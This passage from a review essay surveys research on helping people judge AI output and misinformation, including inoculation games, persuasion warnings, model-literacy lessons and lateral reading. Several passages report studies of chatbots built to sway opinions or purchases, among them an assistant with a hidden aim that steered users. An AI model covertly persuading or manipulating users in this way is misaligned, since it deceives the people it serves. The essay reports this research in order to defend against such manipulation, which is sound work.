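In a hypothetical example, readers believe 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones. After a warning about AI, they believe 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. An experiment that used only false claims would make the warning look successful, because belief in them halved. But readers still believe true claims 40 percentage points more often than false ones, so they have become more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false. If half the claims are true, readers judge 70% correctly both before and after the warning. If nine in ten are true, their accuracy falls from 78% to 62%.

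Comparing the two percentages is not always enough, though. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate discrimination from bias, assumes that each claim gives the reader a stronger or weaker impression of truth, and that she believes it if the impression passes some threshold. In its simplest form, discrimination is

$$d'=z(\text{share of true claims believed})-z(\text{share of false claims believed})$$

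where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. This gives about 1.09 both before and after the warning. A very trusting reader who believed 95% of true claims and 71% of false ones would also score 1.09, although her percentages are only 24 points apart. If a warning changed her answers to 80% and 40%, the gap would grow to 40 points, but she would only have raised her threshold.

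Extra distrust can do harm because people already doubt too much true news, as the review *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) found. Students may also be too sceptical of chatbots. In 46 of the 315 conversations analysed in *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), students ignored a correct suggestion and got the answer wrong. This was more common than following an incorrect suggestion.

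### Inoculation

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed that exposing people to a weakened form of an argument could help them resist persuasion later, much as a vaccine helps the body resist disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) traces how later researchers applied his idea to online misinformation and proposes using it to teach people about AI, by letting them experience AI's failures.

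The best-known example is *Bad News*, an online game that more than a million people have played. Players try to gain followers by spreading misinformation, using tactics such as impersonating people and provoking outrage. The game is meant to help them recognise these tactics later. Early studies found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game. But *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports that when four teams of psychology students repeated one of these studies with more true messages, players' belief in the true messages fell as much, or almost as much, as their belief in the false ones.

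One study of 1,002 people in India found that players became clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones. But it used one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 Indian adults and reversed the order of the sets for about half of them. The game had no detectable effect on how well people told true headlines from false ones, or on their general scepticism.

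Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical overall. But Seabrooke and colleagues cite an earlier reanalysis by two of their team, which found that, in all but two cases, *Bad News* made players more sceptical without improving discrimination. Both reanalyses used signal detection methods, so they probably disagree because of which experiments they included or how they combined them. Simchon and colleagues' result also covers more than *Bad News*. Sander van der Linden, one of Simchon's colleagues on the paper, helped develop the game, and Higham has criticised research on it for several years.

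Feedback seems to help at least a little. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) added exercises to inoculation games that told players whether their judgements were right. Players improved mainly by recognising more of the real news. In the three experiments that Seabrooke and colleagues list, discrimination improved by between 0.06 and 0.19 standard deviations, and one of these gains could have been due to chance.

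The effects of inoculation also fade. Leder and colleagues cite research showing that they fade quickly without exercises to strengthen memory. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* reports that the effects of *Bad News* were still detectable after 13 weeks if players received regular reminders. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* reports that a five-day game helped people recognise misinformation, apparently by increasing their persuasion knowledge, but that the improvement had disappeared by the follow-up.

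Learning to spot manipulation tactics may be less useful against language models. The models that changed political opinions most did so by making large numbers of factual claims, as an honest expert might. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, an assistant with a hidden aim was just as effective without being given a list of manipulation techniques, so users who had learned to spot those techniques might still have followed its advice.

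*Eroding the Truth-Default* suggests that practice on the JudgeGPT website could work as an inoculation, because participants' ratings of who wrote the news items changed during a session. But the ratings moved towards human authorship, so participants may only have become less likely to suspect a machine.

### Warnings before a conversation

A short warning can make people harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) describes two experiments in which chatbots tried to change Americans' political opinions. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1, and in the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise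 one side of an issue.

The warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48% (margin of error 37% to 59%). Telling participants which side the model would take made no clear further difference. The average reduction was about two points on a scale from 0 to 100. The percentage is harder to interpret, because the models argued against most participants' original positions, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again. Some of the change in the unwarned group was therefore probably not persuasion, so the warning may have prevented more than half of the actual persuasion.

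These results fit the persuasion knowledge model. Orchinik and Rand's warning gives readers a reason to think a message is one-sided, but a label that says only that an AI wrote it, like the one Gallegos and colleagues tested, does not. However, Salvi and colleagues also told shoppers that the chatbot would promote certain books, and more than half still chose one of those books.

Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which they take as a sign that the warning was reasonably specific. This result does not show that people became better at judging arguments, because the political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides and the experiments did not compare responses to true and false claims. The same warning might make people resist a chatbot that is correcting a conspiracy theory.

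The researchers measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so it is unclear how long the protection lasts. This matters because someone who sets up a chatbot to mislead people has no reason to display a warning, so users would have to remember one they had seen elsewhere, perhaps months before.

### Lessons in how models work

Teaching people how a model works may also make them harder to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had participants act as a language model in training, predicting words, imitating example answers and choosing between answers to earn a higher score. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels.

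The lesson lowered the chatbot's odds of success by 42%, though the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 65%. With a 42% reduction, a chatbot that would otherwise have persuaded half the participants would persuade about 37%. The success rate fell in all three situations, including the appeal for charity, so the lesson may have made people more resistant in general. Among participants who paid, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause. This result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing small groups of people who had already decided to pay.

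A much shorter lesson did more harm than good in an experiment with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), some students spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. The others read only a general introduction. All then tried eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

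Students who had read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct suggestions, compared with 19%. They therefore accepted correct suggestions about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while the other group did so about 25 points more often. The sample was very small. Puppart and Aru cite another experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error.

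Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop with French pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils learned why models make mistakes, then practised judging answers and improving questions. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot, but half of these questions left out important information and tended to produce poor answers.

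Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete questions, while those who had not attended accepted 67%. Both groups accepted well-written questions about equally often. When workshop pupils used an incomplete question, they were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up (59% against 28%), and their judgements of the chatbot's answers matched the answers' quality more closely. The workshop seems to have made pupils better at telling good from bad rather than more distrustful, although a direct test of whether it made them more selective about which questions they accepted was inconclusive.

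The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the school timetable, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the later session, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also tested pupils after only two days.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A program can also give users more time to think. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists approaches such as delaying the AI's recommendation or asking people to decide for themselves first. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and two co-authors found that such measures reduced reliance on an AI's wrong recommendations more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a company competing for users may be reluctant to adopt them.

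Thinking for longer does not necessarily help people tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. Students in Puppart and Aru's study were less likely to accept wrong suggestions when they took longer to decide, but they were also more likely to reject correct ones. These are correlations, and the students may have spent longer on suggestions they already doubted.

The kind of information people think about may matter more. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which an AI's explanations made people trust both its correct and its incorrect suggestions more. Giving sources led people to rely more on correct suggestions and less on incorrect ones.

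### Children and adolescents

Children will form many of their expectations about machines before they know how models work. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas reviewed studies with mixed results. In some, young children preferred a person to a robot even when the person had been inaccurate. In others, children tended to think that artificial agents don't make mistakes and preferred them as guides. In 2023, Anna-Elisabeth Baumann and her colleagues found that five-year-olds preferred to learn from an accurate robot rather than an inaccurate person, while three-year-olds showed no clear preference.

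As they get older, children increasingly trust voice assistants for facts and people for personal information. The study that found this also found that these choices, though they seem sensible, were unrelated to how much the children thought each source could know. They may have learned which source people usually ask about each subject without learning why.

Much of this research concerns robots and voice assistants, which usually give short answers, so it may not apply to a chatbot that can argue and flatter. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas cite evidence that adolescents and adults are inconsistent in how carefully they judge AI and often rely on familiarity and apparent neutrality. Clerc and colleagues mention an earlier study of pupils using ChatGPT for science problems, in which those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling well-written questions from incomplete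 ones.

### Are sophisticated users more exposed?

Maynard suspects that educated people and experienced users may be more exposed than others because they use AI more and are confident in their own checking. He adds that someone who works with a chatbot all day may come to treat its suggestions as part of her own thinking, and that clever people may be better at finding reasons for a belief that AI has given them. He bases the last point on research by Dan Kahan and his colleagues, in which people with better numerical skills were more politically divided because they used those skills to defend their own side.

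Maynard accepts that experience could equally make people better judges of AI. His idea was untested when he wrote, and the evidence so far concerns only parts of it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who used ChatGPT generally overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI overestimated more. This supports Maynard's point about confidence, but people can overestimate their results without being easy to mislead.

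Studies differ on whether people who use or understand AI are harder for it to influence. Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade about conspiracy theories. Puppart and Aru cite a study in which clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended as those who knew it very well. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, neither education nor expertise in AI clearly predicted whether a chatbot would persuade someone.

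General reasoning ability may both help and hurt. *Susceptibility to Online Misinformation*, which combined 31 experiments with 11,561 participants, found that more analytic people were better at telling true news from false. They also showed more partisan bias, as Kahan's work would predict. The experiments used news headlines, so they are weak evidence about long conversations with a model. A better test of Maynard's idea would give people of differing ability and experience both good and bad advice from the same chatbot, and compare how well they tell the two apart.

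### Defences that can outlast a model

People who recognise machine text by the words it overuses can lose this ability when a new model appears, as one of Russell and colleagues' experts did. What users know about a model's accuracy can also become outdated. A user who has learned that a chatbot is bad at arithmetic may keep rejecting its sums after the developer has fixed the problem. She may also trust a new version on subjects where it has become worse.

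Knowledge about the people behind a model should last longer than knowledge about the model itself. Whoever operates a chatbot can give any version of it hidden instructions, so Orchinik and Rand's warning would still be accurate after an update. The warning gives users a reason to ask who runs the service and what they want, though users can't rely on it to identify which answers are wrong.

Provenance records, which show where a text came from, also work regardless of its style. A publisher's software can calculate a short code from an article and sign it with a secret digital key. A reader's software can then use the matching public key to check that the article came from that publisher and that nobody has changed it since. This would help expose a forged newspaper article even if the forgery were perfectly written.

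But anyone can copy an article's text without its record, and a missing record is suspicious only if most honest publishers attach one. A valid record also doesn't show that the article is true. A record would do little for someone asking a chatbot for advice, since she already knows where the answer came from.

Readers can still check a machine's answer elsewhere. Wei and Shang recommend lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out who is behind it and what independent sources say. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on a site and were misled by features such as a professional-looking logo. The fact-checkers quickly opened other pages to look up the organisation behind the site, and reached better conclusions in less time.

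The historians' difficulties give some support to Maynard's view that expertise can be poor protection, although people, not machines, made the websites. The historians had spent years learning to read documents closely, but that skill is of limited use against a page designed to look trustworthy. Lateral reading should hold up better as models improve, because it does not depend on finding faults in the writing. It does require independent sources, which may become harder to find as more of the web is machine-written.
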